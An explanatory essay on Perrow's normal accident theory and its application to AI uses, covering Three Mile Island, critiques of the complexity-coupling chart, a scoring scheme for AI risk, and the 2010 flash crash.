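# Where AI applications fall on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling

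## Perrow's chart of interactions and coupling

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have serious accidents even when the people running them are careful. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999). He sorted technologies and organizations by two properties. The first is whether their parts interact in expected, visible sequences or in unplanned, hidden ones. The second is how much slack there is between the parts when something goes wrong. These two properties form a chart with four cells. Perrow argued that systems in the cell that combines hidden interactions with little slack will eventually have accidents that no one could foresee.

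Perrow drew the chart for reactors, ships, dams and universities, long before programs trained on data began to trade securities, steer cars or advise doctors. We can judge these newer systems by the same two properties, complexity and coupling, if we keep to his definitions, which are narrower than the everyday meanings of those words.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat from the radioactive core to the secondary circuit, where water boiled into steam and drove the turbine. Dick Piccard (2011), in a course review of *Normal Accidents*, retells Perrow's account of the accident on March 28, 1979. The secondary pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked past a seal in the purifying equipment and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but their flow was blocked by valves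 that someone had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed. The reactor shut itself down, but its core kept producing heat, and pressure in the primary circuit rose until a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open, while a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed.

That light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Perrow (1981) notes in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the plant had added the light as an inexpensive fix after the same valve failed once before. All four failures (the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve, the misleading light) occurred within thirteen seconds. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons, about a third of the coolant.

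The operators then made matters worse by doing what they had learned to do. Other pumps were forcing cold water into the core, but the readings for the pressurizer, a surge tank that cushions the pipes against shocks, were climbing, and the operators feared that it would fill completely. No instrument measured the water level in the core itself. They reduced the flow of water, and over half the core melted. The President's Commission on the accident mostly blamed the operators. Outside consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, blamed the equipment design, the displays, the procedures and the training. Perrow agreed with the consultants, with good reason, because the operators had to decide whether to reduce the flow before they could know what kind of accident they were in. New instructions after the accident favored keeping the water flowing. Within months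 they proved dangerous at another plant and were replaced with something close to the old ones.

Perrow adds in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the staff would have handled any of them easily on its own but could not handle the combination. He uses both "system accident" and "normal accident" for an accident that arises from the unforeseen interaction of several failures. A component failure accident follows from a failed part or a plain mistake in a way that the designers could anticipate. "Normal" here does not refer to frequency. By Perrow's estimate, as Piccard reports it, American nuclear plants filed some 3,000 event reports a year, of which about a tenth described accidents and the rest lesser incidents. Between 5 and 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of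 them without public consequences.

### Complex and linear interactions

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the expected sequence of operation or if people can see it happening. Complex interactions are unplanned, or were planned and then forgotten, and operators cannot see them or cannot immediately understand them. *Accidents, Normal* lists eight features that produce complex interactions: proximity, common-mode connections, interconnected subsystems, limited substitutions, feedback loops, multiple controls that interact, indirect information, and limited understanding of the process. Linear systems have the opposite features, such as widely separated parts and instruments that take direct measurements.

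Proximity is the easiest to picture. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow describes a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed and thinned, then flowed along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo affected the engine room only because the two were close together, since no designer had linked the cargo to the engine.

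A common-mode connection is one part that serves several others, so its failure disturbs all of them. Perrow's usual example is a chemical plant that saves fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another. If the heat exchanger fails, both stages go wrong at once and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. If the heat goes back to an earlier stage, the plant also has a feedback loop, because a disturbance downstream can return to its source.

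Indirect information means that operators infer the state of the system instead of observing it directly, as with the light at Three Mile Island. Perrow found the same fault at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. A routing device there constantly sent a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. When a 46-cent chip failed, the zero became a two. NORAD's staff knew what they had set the equipment to send but had no monitor showing what it was sending.

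Three Mile Island also illustrates limited understanding. Its designers had not conceived that the fuel's metal cladding could react with the cooling water as it did, and an adviser to the official overseeing the recovery heard that the reaction would not happen. It released hydrogen, which exploded 33 hours into the accident and produced about half the pressure the containment building could withstand.

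A system can have many parts, advanced engineering and long production runs and still have linear interactions. Perrow writes that building an F-16 fighter is anything but simple, and yet it is linear. An assembly line is linear because a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end. A crane dropping its load on a boiler is outside the normal sequence, but that interaction is linear too, because the crane operator can see exactly what will follow. Universities are complex even though they have little sophisticated machinery. Perrow also insists that the difference is one of degree. Linear interactions predominate in every system, and Piccard estimates that a safe system is perhaps 99 percent linear and a vulnerable one 90 percent.

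### Tight and loose coupling

Coupling describes how a disturbance spreads through a system. In a tightly coupled system it spreads at once, while in a loosely coupled one it meets delay, slack or a substitute. *Normal Accidents* describes a tightly coupled process as one that cannot wait, has steps in a fixed order, and can reach its goal by only one method. There is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff, and the only buffers and substitutes are those the designers built in, because nobody will be able to improvise others. A buffer is anything that absorbs a disturbance before it spreads, such as time, stock, spare capacity or a person who checks the work.

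The Plainest way to compare designs of the same machine is by how long operators have to find out what is wrong. If the water supply failed, the steam generators in reactors of the Three Mile Island type could boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow gives 15 minutes for one rival reactor design and 30 for another.

A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. When one part fails, people can understand what is happening but cannot isolate that part from the rest. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Unexpected interactions are common and people even value them, but another teacher can take over a class, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can withdraw a bad decision.

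Operators of tightly coupled systems can sometimes improvise. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed for that job; one soon failed, but the other ran for days. Loose coupling also does not guarantee safety. Perrow observed that designers of loosely coupled systems tend to rely on the slack and leave out even obvious safety devices.

### The four cells

Perrow's chart plots coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top, and interactions from linear on the left to complex on the right.

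| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, some continuous processing such as drugs and bread | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, recombinant DNA, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, assembly lines, trade schools, agencies with a single goal such as the post office | Universities, research and development firms, agencies with many goals such as welfare departments, military adventures, mining |

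Some of these systems sit close to a border. Perrow put airways and junior colleges near the center of the chart. In the book, mining is only slightly more complex than linear, and in the 2001 article he groups it with the linear systems. The article lists marine transport among the complex and tightly coupled systems, but the book describes a hurried tanker as moving toward that cell, which implies that an ordinary voyage starts outside it.

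Electric power grids belong in the upper half of the chart. *Keeping the Lights On* (Brown, 2018) explains that a grid is tightly coupled by Perrow's definition because producers must generate electricity at the moment customers use it, and storing it is rarely economical. Placing grids on the interaction axis requires a closer look at how they fail. In 1981, Perrow called electrical power distribution "fairly benign," though able to cause considerable harm.

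Perrow thought each cell needs a different kind of management. Tight coupling requires central control, because responses must be fast and only people at the top of the organization see the whole system. Complex interactions require decentralized control, because only the people nearest to a small, odd failure are likely to understand it. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, applies this reasoning to each cell. A linear, loose system can use either arrangement. A linear, tight one should centralize, and a complex, loose one should decentralize. A complex, tight system needs to do both at once, which Perrow thought no organization could manage. Researchers who study what they call high reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers, disagree. They point to crews that follow strict procedure in quiet periods and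 let whoever is closest to the problem take charge when trouble comes.

Owners accept complexity and tight coupling to gain efficiency. Reusing waste heat, for example, is cheaper than buying new fuel. American utilities adopted a navy reactor design and scaled it up to save money. Canadian reactors, which Perrow describes as reportedly more forgiving, were far less efficient.

### Catastrophic potential

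A system's position on the chart does not show how many people an accident would kill. Perrow treats that as a separate question and calls it catastrophic potential, which in *Accidents, Normal* means the capacity to kill hundreds of people at once or to contaminate large amounts of land and the living things on it. *Normal Accidents* divides victims into operators, users such as passengers, bystanders, and future generations. In a passage quoted in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s 1985 review of the book, Perrow sets a somewhat lower threshold for users, over 100 deaths, and adds that his analysis would be the same at 200. He did not count operators. He also excluded ordinary pollution because it is not an accident, and the reviewer thought this a serious gap.

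A system's potential for catastrophe has to be considered separately from the two axes. Dams are linear, so Perrow does not expect system accidents from them, but he recalls in *Normal Accidents* that the collapse of a mining company's small dam in 1972 wiped out the community of Buffalo Creek, West Virginia. When the Teton dam failed in Idaho, there were a few hours of warning and only a few people died. Universities are complex but have no potential for catastrophe.

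Catastrophes also require bad luck. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's figures, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants in 20 years that had the potential to do the same. Those releases lacked Bhopal's other circumstances, such as the wind direction and a dense population nearby that had no warning. The absence of a past catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a system could not kill hundreds of people.

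Perrow based his recommendations on the combination of interactions and coupling. He argued that systems with extensive catastrophic potential should be abandoned, cut back sharply, or redesigned to make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. After weighing that potential against the cost of alternatives, he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricting some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerating and improving the other systems, including chemical plants.

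### The test for a system accident

Perrow used the term "system accident" sparingly. In a pure system accident, he wrote in 2001, no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) likewise says that everyone tries very hard to play safe, but an unexpected interaction of failures still brings the system down. He therefore excluded Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the loss of the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because he attributed them all to large, avoidable mistakes. He also excluded Fukushima, because the utility finally admitted that it had known of the earthquake and tsunami dangers and ignored them. He excluded the 2008 financial crisis for a similar reason. Complexity and tight coupling helped it spread, but people inside and outside the banks had been warning of it for years.

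Three Mile Island does not fit Perrow's theory well. Perrow conceded that the people running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, and he wrote in 1981 that three auxiliary pumps had been out of service in violation of federal rules. There had also been warnings. In 1977 the same kind of valve stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the injection in the same way, while their reactor was running at only about 9 percent of capacity. An engineer at another utility had described the mechanism in a report that reached the regulator sixteen months before the Three Mile Island accident.

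Perrow answered that greater care would only have postponed the accident, since one was eventually inevitable at a plant of this kind. He also argued that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, from among thousands of others that came to nothing. This is persuasive for a memo lost in the files, but much less so for a rule that the plant was breaking. It does clarify that the test is whether ordinary care would have prevented the accident, which the presence of some carelessness does not settle. Investigators will sometimes disagree about the answer, but they will agree for most well-known disasters, and most of those are component failure accidents, including some in complex, tightly coupled systems.

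### How systems move

A system's position on the chart can change. Perrow's standard example is air traffic control, which used to be more complex and more tightly coupled. Rules that keep aircraft a set distance apart and in narrow lanes created slack between flights, so a late or confused pilot no longer disturbs everyone nearby. Perrow believed that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had become more linear, more loosely coupled, or both. The jet engine, for example, is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Designers can also divide a system into modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others.

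Systems often move in the other direction more quickly. The captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, who had to catch a high tide or wait five days for the next, took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands at full speed. He met fishing boats, turned late, and found that he had left the helm on automatic. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. In Perrow's reading, schedule pressure had brought hazards closer together and used up the slack. Changes in the law can do the same to a whole industry. American banks had to keep commercial and investment business apart after the Depression, but Congress removed that barrier between modules in 1999 by letting banks recombine the two.

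A system's position on the chart can change within a day. SINTEF cites the organizational theorist Karl Weick on the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, when the airport was crowded, the aircraft were large for the runway and visibility was poor. These conditions made the airport more complex and tightly coupled than usual for the controllers, and each misunderstood radio message made it more so. SINTEF found something similar in a blowout at the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A. The planners had thought the well somewhat complex, but they had not thought the job itself particularly complex or dangerous. Once gas was rising through the sea around the platform, supply ships could not bring the drilling mud the crew needed because they might ignite the gas. An assessment made only when a system is running quietly would miss such changes. SINTEF also lists the objection that both of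 Perrow's terms are too vague to test. His examples alone cannot settle that dispute about measurement.

By 2001 Perrow thought the number of risky systems was growing, and he suggested new entries for the chart, including global financial markets and genetic engineering. He also named hospital procedures, medical equipment and software failures as possibilities that people were only beginning to recognize. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) writes in its note on *Normal Accidents* that many health care organizations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

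The same article also discusses the widespread fear that computers unable to read the year 2000 would fail together and cause further failures in one another. Repairs prevented most of the failures, and those that did occur, in cash machines, power plants, traffic lights and elsewhere, stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as one plant or one aircraft, each of which may be only loosely coupled to its neighbors. A power plant, for example, can be tightly coupled internally while the region around it has other plants to draw on. A judgment about coupling therefore has to name the system's boundary, especially when one AI model serves many unrelated users.

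## How a system's position is judged, and how far judges agree

Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgment, without a scale for either axis. In a note to *Normal Accidents*, he admitted that he might have inferred some placements from "a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents" instead of from the systems' properties. For example, if air traffic control causes few accidents, an analyst may assume that it cannot be very complex or tightly coupled, and then look for evidence of this. Perrow saw no way around this circularity, because he had developed the scheme by examining the same systems. The remedy he proposed was to apply more rigorous concepts and to examine systems that the book had left out. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes the note in full.

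AI uses are systems of that kind, but they can test the scheme only if judges place them on the chart based on their design. When an AI use is known for a spectacular failure, judges may be tempted to place it based on that failure, which is the reasoning Perrow warned about.

### Disagreements about the same system

Experts have placed air traffic control in very different parts of the chart. Perrow put airways near the center, but the opening of *Accidents, Normal* lists the air transport system, with its weather information, traffic control and airfields, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. High reliability researchers cite air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled system with very few accidents. Leveson and her co-authors, most of them engineers, reply that it is neither. They cite the spacing between aircraft and note that the system's designers divided the airspace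 into sectors that do not interact and limited the handoffs between controllers.

Some of this disagreement is about boundaries, since a single control sector has more slack than the whole air transport system. Some comes from giving an entire industry one position when the systems within it differ. Perrow put space missions in the complex, tightly coupled cell, while Leveson and colleagues write that spacecraft designers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs. But *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) treats the Space Shuttle as the opposite extreme from air traffic control. The Shuttle had about 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any time it had more than 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with problems not fully resolved.

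The judges also define coupling differently, so two of them could agree on every fact about a system and still put it in different cells. Perrow defines it mainly by slack. Dulac and colleagues define it by the number and strength of the links between parts, and conclude that tight coupling leads to complex interactions. That definition means the two axes are no longer independent, and makes it hard to place a dam, which Perrow considered tightly coupled but linear.

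In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that Perrow's ill-defined concepts leave it unclear which accidents the theory covers, and he objects that it has no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. Perrow does list features that an analyst can look for in any design, such as common-mode connections and feedback loops, but the lists include no weights and no threshold for how many common-mode connections make a system complex. Hopkins's objection is therefore serious for systems near a border. It matters much less for systems at the extremes, such as reactors and assembly lines, which few people would confuse.

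### Accident rates as a test

Leveson and colleagues argue that if Perrow were right, the complex and tightly coupled industries would have the most accidents, but they do not. When they made this argument, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in over 60 years, and commercial aircraft had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining, which Perrow put low on the chart, has always been dangerous, and so have oil refineries and chemical plants, which Leveson and colleagues count as manufacturing.

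The last example is a mistake, because Perrow charted chemical plants among the complex and tightly coupled systems, separately from manufacturing. He also never claimed that mines were safe. His theory predicts that most mine accidents will be component failure accidents, and it does not rank industries by their total number of accidents. System accidents are rare even in complex, tightly coupled systems, because several things have to go wrong in the right combination.

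This reply defends the theory, but if a long quiet period counts as luck and an accident counts as confirmation, no record could contradict it. Leveson and colleagues make this point about the near-accidents with nuclear weapons that the political scientist Scott Sagan collected, which could show either how lucky the world has been or how well the safeguards work. Calling an accident "inevitable" also means little in practice without a timescale. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites an argument by the management researcher Samir Shrivastava and his co-authors that an inevitable accident may not matter if the expected wait is longer than the system's working life.

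Hopkins's other main objection is that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents. Perrow would have agreed, since he called component failure accidents vastly more frequent. The smaller category still deserves attention where one accident could kill hundreds of people. But we would learn little about most of an AI application's accidents by placing it in the complex, tightly coupled cell, because most will have ordinary causes and remedies.

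Leveson and colleagues also object to comparing systems with different hazards. Perrow noted that bakeries transform materials, as chemical plants do, and attributed bakeries' safety to their linear interactions. The critics answer that a bakery would be safe from explosions even if its interactions were complex, because it holds nothing that could release enough energy to cause one. They are right about this, which is a good reason to judge a system's catastrophic potential separately from its complexity and coupling.

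### Whether better design can prevent system accidents

Dulac and colleagues call Perrow "overly pessimistic" because, they say, he considers only one safety measure, redundancy, meaning spare parts or extra safeguards that take over when others fail. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they argue that other measures work better, often by making a system simpler. Engineers can replace a hazardous material, loosen the coupling, or install interlocks, which are fixed devices that override any controller when a limit is passed. Some protections, such as lifeboats on a ship, do not depend on predicting the accident.

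The criticism overstates Perrow's position, because redesign was one of his recommendations. The two sides differ on how often owners can redesign a system at an acceptable cost. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but Perrow did not believe this of nuclear power as the United States had built it.

Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies her approach to AI. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, then look for hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses. They either redesign the system so that it cannot enter a hazardous state or add controls that return it to a normal one. In this view, accidents can happen without a failed part, because components that all meet their specifications can still interact harmfully.

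Perrow's system accidents begin with failures. But a learned controller, a program whose behavior comes from training data instead of written rules, could do exactly what its training rewarded and still push a plant into a dangerous state. A judge should therefore look for harmful interactions between working parts as well as between broken ones.

Kroll and colleagues also argue that the best-known disasters (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and the *Challenger*) were foreseeable, because people knew of the risks beforehand but did not act on them. Perrow likewise called Chernobyl, Bhopal and the *Challenger* avoidable, and later said that Fukushima was not a system accident either, which leaves only Three Mile Island in dispute.

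### Wolf's study of US refineries

Frederick Wolf tried to replace judgment with measurement. He tested Perrow's theory on American oil refineries in a doctoral dissertation (2000) and an article, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes his method. Wolf modeled a refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the nodes where they connect and operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. He calculated an index of complexity from the numbers of units, pipes and nodes and from knowledge of the refining process. The index represented the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries that were both highly complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material,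 and more fires and explosions.

A companion paper on coupling, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), compared the resources available to each refinery with its record of accidental releases, using a sample of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. The relationship was statistically significant (p = .01). Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. Two refineries with identical equipment could therefore differ in coupling because one has less money for staff and maintenance.

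Wolf's study answers two of Leveson's objections, because it compares only refineries, whose hazards are similar enough for a fair comparison, and measures individual plants instead of assigning one position to the whole industry. But the results support a weaker claim than Perrow's. They show that complexity and scarce resources go together with accidents in refineries, though not that unforeseeable interactions caused those accidents. A refinery with more units and pipes has more places to leak, so accidents would probably rise with an index based on those numbers even without unexpected interactions. The accident counts also do not separate system accidents from component failure accidents. As Sammarco points out, the index does not transfer to other kinds of systems.

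Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, looked for a more general measure. He mapped which variables in a computer system depend on which others, then counted features such as the number of independent paths through the map. Thirty-two volunteers operated a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated office lighting system, and he discarded the answers of four whose ratings looked unreliable. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for predictability, or how well people could anticipate what the system would do, fell from 4.38 for the simpler version to 2.42 for the complex one in the first of three scenarios. The rating for observability, or how well the system showed its current state, fell only from 4.38 to 3.79.

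Five of Sammarco's 15 measures correlated with these ratings. The experiment covered one system, and the volunteers were mostly technical staff. It did not measure coupling, and the volunteers were not asked to place a system on Perrow's chart, so it does not show how often independent judges would agree on its position. Sammarco's method would also be hard to apply to a neural network, where nearly every output can depend on nearly every input.

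### A scoring scheme for AI systems

Williams and Yampolskiy, computer scientists at the University of Louisville, adapted Perrow's axes to AI. In their scheme, the analyst first draws boundaries between the AI, the system around it and the environment. They advise repeating the analysis with different boundaries, because deciding where to draw them requires some intuition.

The analyst then lists the AI's targets, which are the things its output can affect. For a program in a chemical plant, these could include an electrical signal, the movement of a valve, the flow through it, or the reaction downstream. For each target, the analyst estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the AI. Next, the analyst is meant to score coupling and complexity from 1 to 5, but the conversion table has only three levels, and the paper gives no rule for matching scores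 to levels.

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium risk | High risk | Catastrophic risk |
| **Medium** | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| **Low** | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

A second table estimates damage and likely victims based on the energy in the system and the "knowledge gap," the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it.

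Four more ratings describe whether a person could intervene in time. Time delay is how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude. Observability runs from 0 for a black box to 5 for a system whose workings are trivial to understand. Human attention is how many hours a day someone monitors the AI, or the time between checks. Correctability runs from 0 to 5 and is high if operators can switch the AI off without disruption or a backup can quickly take over.

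One of Williams and Yampolskiy's cases is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users manipulated into producing hate speech. They name one target, the creation of tweets, and give the maximum damage as loss of reputation. They rate both coupling and complexity as high because social networks are highly connected and social interactions are subtle. The conversion table therefore gives a result of "catastrophic." The other table gives low damage, limited to users and staff, because a chatbot has low energy and a medium knowledge gap. Tay posted within seconds, while its operators' attention was on the order of minutes. Its observability was 1 and its correctability was 2. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend having a person check each tweet before it is posted.

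Some of these scores are hard to defend. The authors say that Microsoft took Tay offline with no practical downside, so by their own definition its correctability should have been high. They also describe its damage potential as high in the text but rate it low in the table. The most serious problem is the label "catastrophic" for a chatbot that could embarrass a company. The first table combines only coupling and complexity, so it can at most indicate how prone a system is to system accidents, not how many people one would harm.

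The scheme works better as a list of questions. Asking about each target separately shows that one AI can have several positions. The paper rates a robot vacuum cleaner as medium risk for its movement around a home but low risk for the cleanliness of the floor, because dirt builds up slowly and the owner can sweep. The same example shows that estimates of maximum damage can be too low. The original estimate was a few hundred dollars, but a footnote added later describes a similar robot that became tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her.

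### A procedure for placing AI uses

A placement should start by stating the system's boundary. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a short note on aviation safety, lists the six components Perrow considered: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. Going through all six prevents a judge from placing an AI model on its own. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a large model as a single component seems to reduce the number of interactions but only hides them inside the model. A part's record in one system is also weak evidence about its behavior in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 by pointing to its success in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX-8, Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and fatal accidents followed.

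The boundary should also reflect how people work in practice. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss "practical drift," the gradual departure of daily practice from written procedure. Staff used to working with plenty of slack may be unprepared when an emergency requires close coordination. A judge should therefore consider the most demanding conditions the system is likely to face, as well as ordinary ones.

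For coupling, the most useful question is whether a person can act before the harm occurs:

time to harm > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to correct

If this holds with a comfortable margin, the system is loosely coupled with respect to that harm. If it does not, the system is tightly coupled, unless an interlock or another buffer stops the harm first. Williams and Yampolskiy's four ratings can be used to estimate the terms. Time delay gives a first estimate of the left side, attention and observability determine how quickly someone will notice and diagnose the problem, and correctability determines the rest. These ratings are closer to Perrow's idea of coupling than Williams and Yampolskiy's own coupling score, which mostly measures how connected the parts are.

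The response times used to judge coupling should be those of the actual staff. People who supervise automation pay less attention as it takes over more of the work, and they lose the skill to take control when it fails. Tay was tightly coupled because its posts became public in seconds, while its operators needed minutes to respond. If an employee had approved each post before it was published, the coupling would have been loose. An AI that only advises is likewise more loosely coupled than one that acts, unless the reviewer approves everything without reading it.

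Judges need to estimate catastrophic potential separately and state which safeguards they assume will fail. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls cooling at a nuclear plant. If the component fails but the backup cooling works, the plant loses a day's production. If the backup also fails, the plant could lose its core, and if the containment fails too, the accident could harm millions of people. Judges may disagree about the worst case because they assume different numbers of failures.

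The judge should then ask what machine learning adds, by comparing the system without it, with it advising, and with it acting. A system may have been complex and tightly coupled before anyone added AI, but learning can also create new interactions. Engineers found an early example in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. During long quiet periods, the incoming signals carried too little information to keep the settings accurate, and the settings drifted until the controller suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the missing information, so the controller corrected its settings and became stable again. An operator unfamiliar with this behavior, called "bursting", would see a reliable machine fail and recover for no apparent reason.

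Tools that explain an AI's behavior can shorten the time to diagnose a problem, but a wrong explanation can lengthen it. An AI that reports only that something is wrong may be easier to repair than one that confidently gives the wrong reason. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which a program explained a simulated household robot's failures with about 90 percent accuracy and helped inexperienced users correct them. They also note that two conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island.

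Finally, the judge should apply Perrow's strict test to any accident in the record by asking whether ordinary care would have prevented it. By Williams and Yampolskiy's own account, a person checking each tweet would have kept Tay's hate speech from reaching the public, so the case was a component failure accident despite its "catastrophic" score. A preventable accident can still reveal a hidden connection or show that operators had less time than anyone thought, and the judge should count those facts when placing the system.

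## Algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when to buy or sell, at what price, or how to split a large order into small ones. US regulators have investigated two algorithmic trading accidents in detail, the flash crash of 2010 and the trading loss at Knight Capital in 2012. The programs mainly involved in both followed written rules, so the accidents show where automated markets stood on Perrow's chart before machine learning.

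### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US stock indexes, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took almost five months to publish their full explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints its executive summary.

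The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the outstanding offers to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas.

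The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the whole market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The same company had sold this many contracts in a day once before, by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that day, compared with 20 minutes on May 6.

The first buyers were probably middlemen, including high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very large amounts quickly but hold little at any moment. The high-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total over those minutes. The sell program reacted to the higher volume by selling faster, a feedback loop of the kind on Perrow's list. The price fell about 3 percent in four minutes.

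With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to climb, although the sell program kept running until about 2:51.

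By then arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-Minis and selling either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. The sudden drop triggered automatic pauses in the systems of many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares. Their staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave the firm with only one side of a deal, and whether there had been some disaster they had not heard about. Many firms traded less, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some traded by hand but could follow only part of the market, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

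Investors' orders to sell at the best available price now found almost no buyers. Some were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market that market makers posted to meet their obligation to quote at all times. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 price. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* counts 20,761 such trades in 326 securities. The rest stood, so an investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price could not have the sale cancelled. Such sales were unusual, since over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

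### The dispute over the cause

Many readers took the staff report to mean that one large order had caused the crash. The trade publication FOW, for example, headlined its summary *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to the economic news from Europe and the shortage of buyers before the order arrived.

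The timing of the order's sales also raised doubts, because about half of them came after 2:45, when the E-Mini was already recovering. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who described the inquiry to an industry conference, answered in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the order had worked indirectly. He said second-by-second data showed how the order changed other traders' behavior over several minutes, so its own sales did not have to coincide with each fall in the price.

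Berman also rejected two common views of high-frequency traders. He saw no sign that they had started a wave of selling, since 17 such firms accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the money traded in the stock market that day, about the same share as on the days before and after. They also did not steady prices, since about half of their orders used up other people's offers, and they became net sellers along with the rest of the market as the crash approached.

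In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with manipulating the E-Mini market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may also have contributed to the fall by discouraging buyers, but his conviction does not establish how much they contributed.

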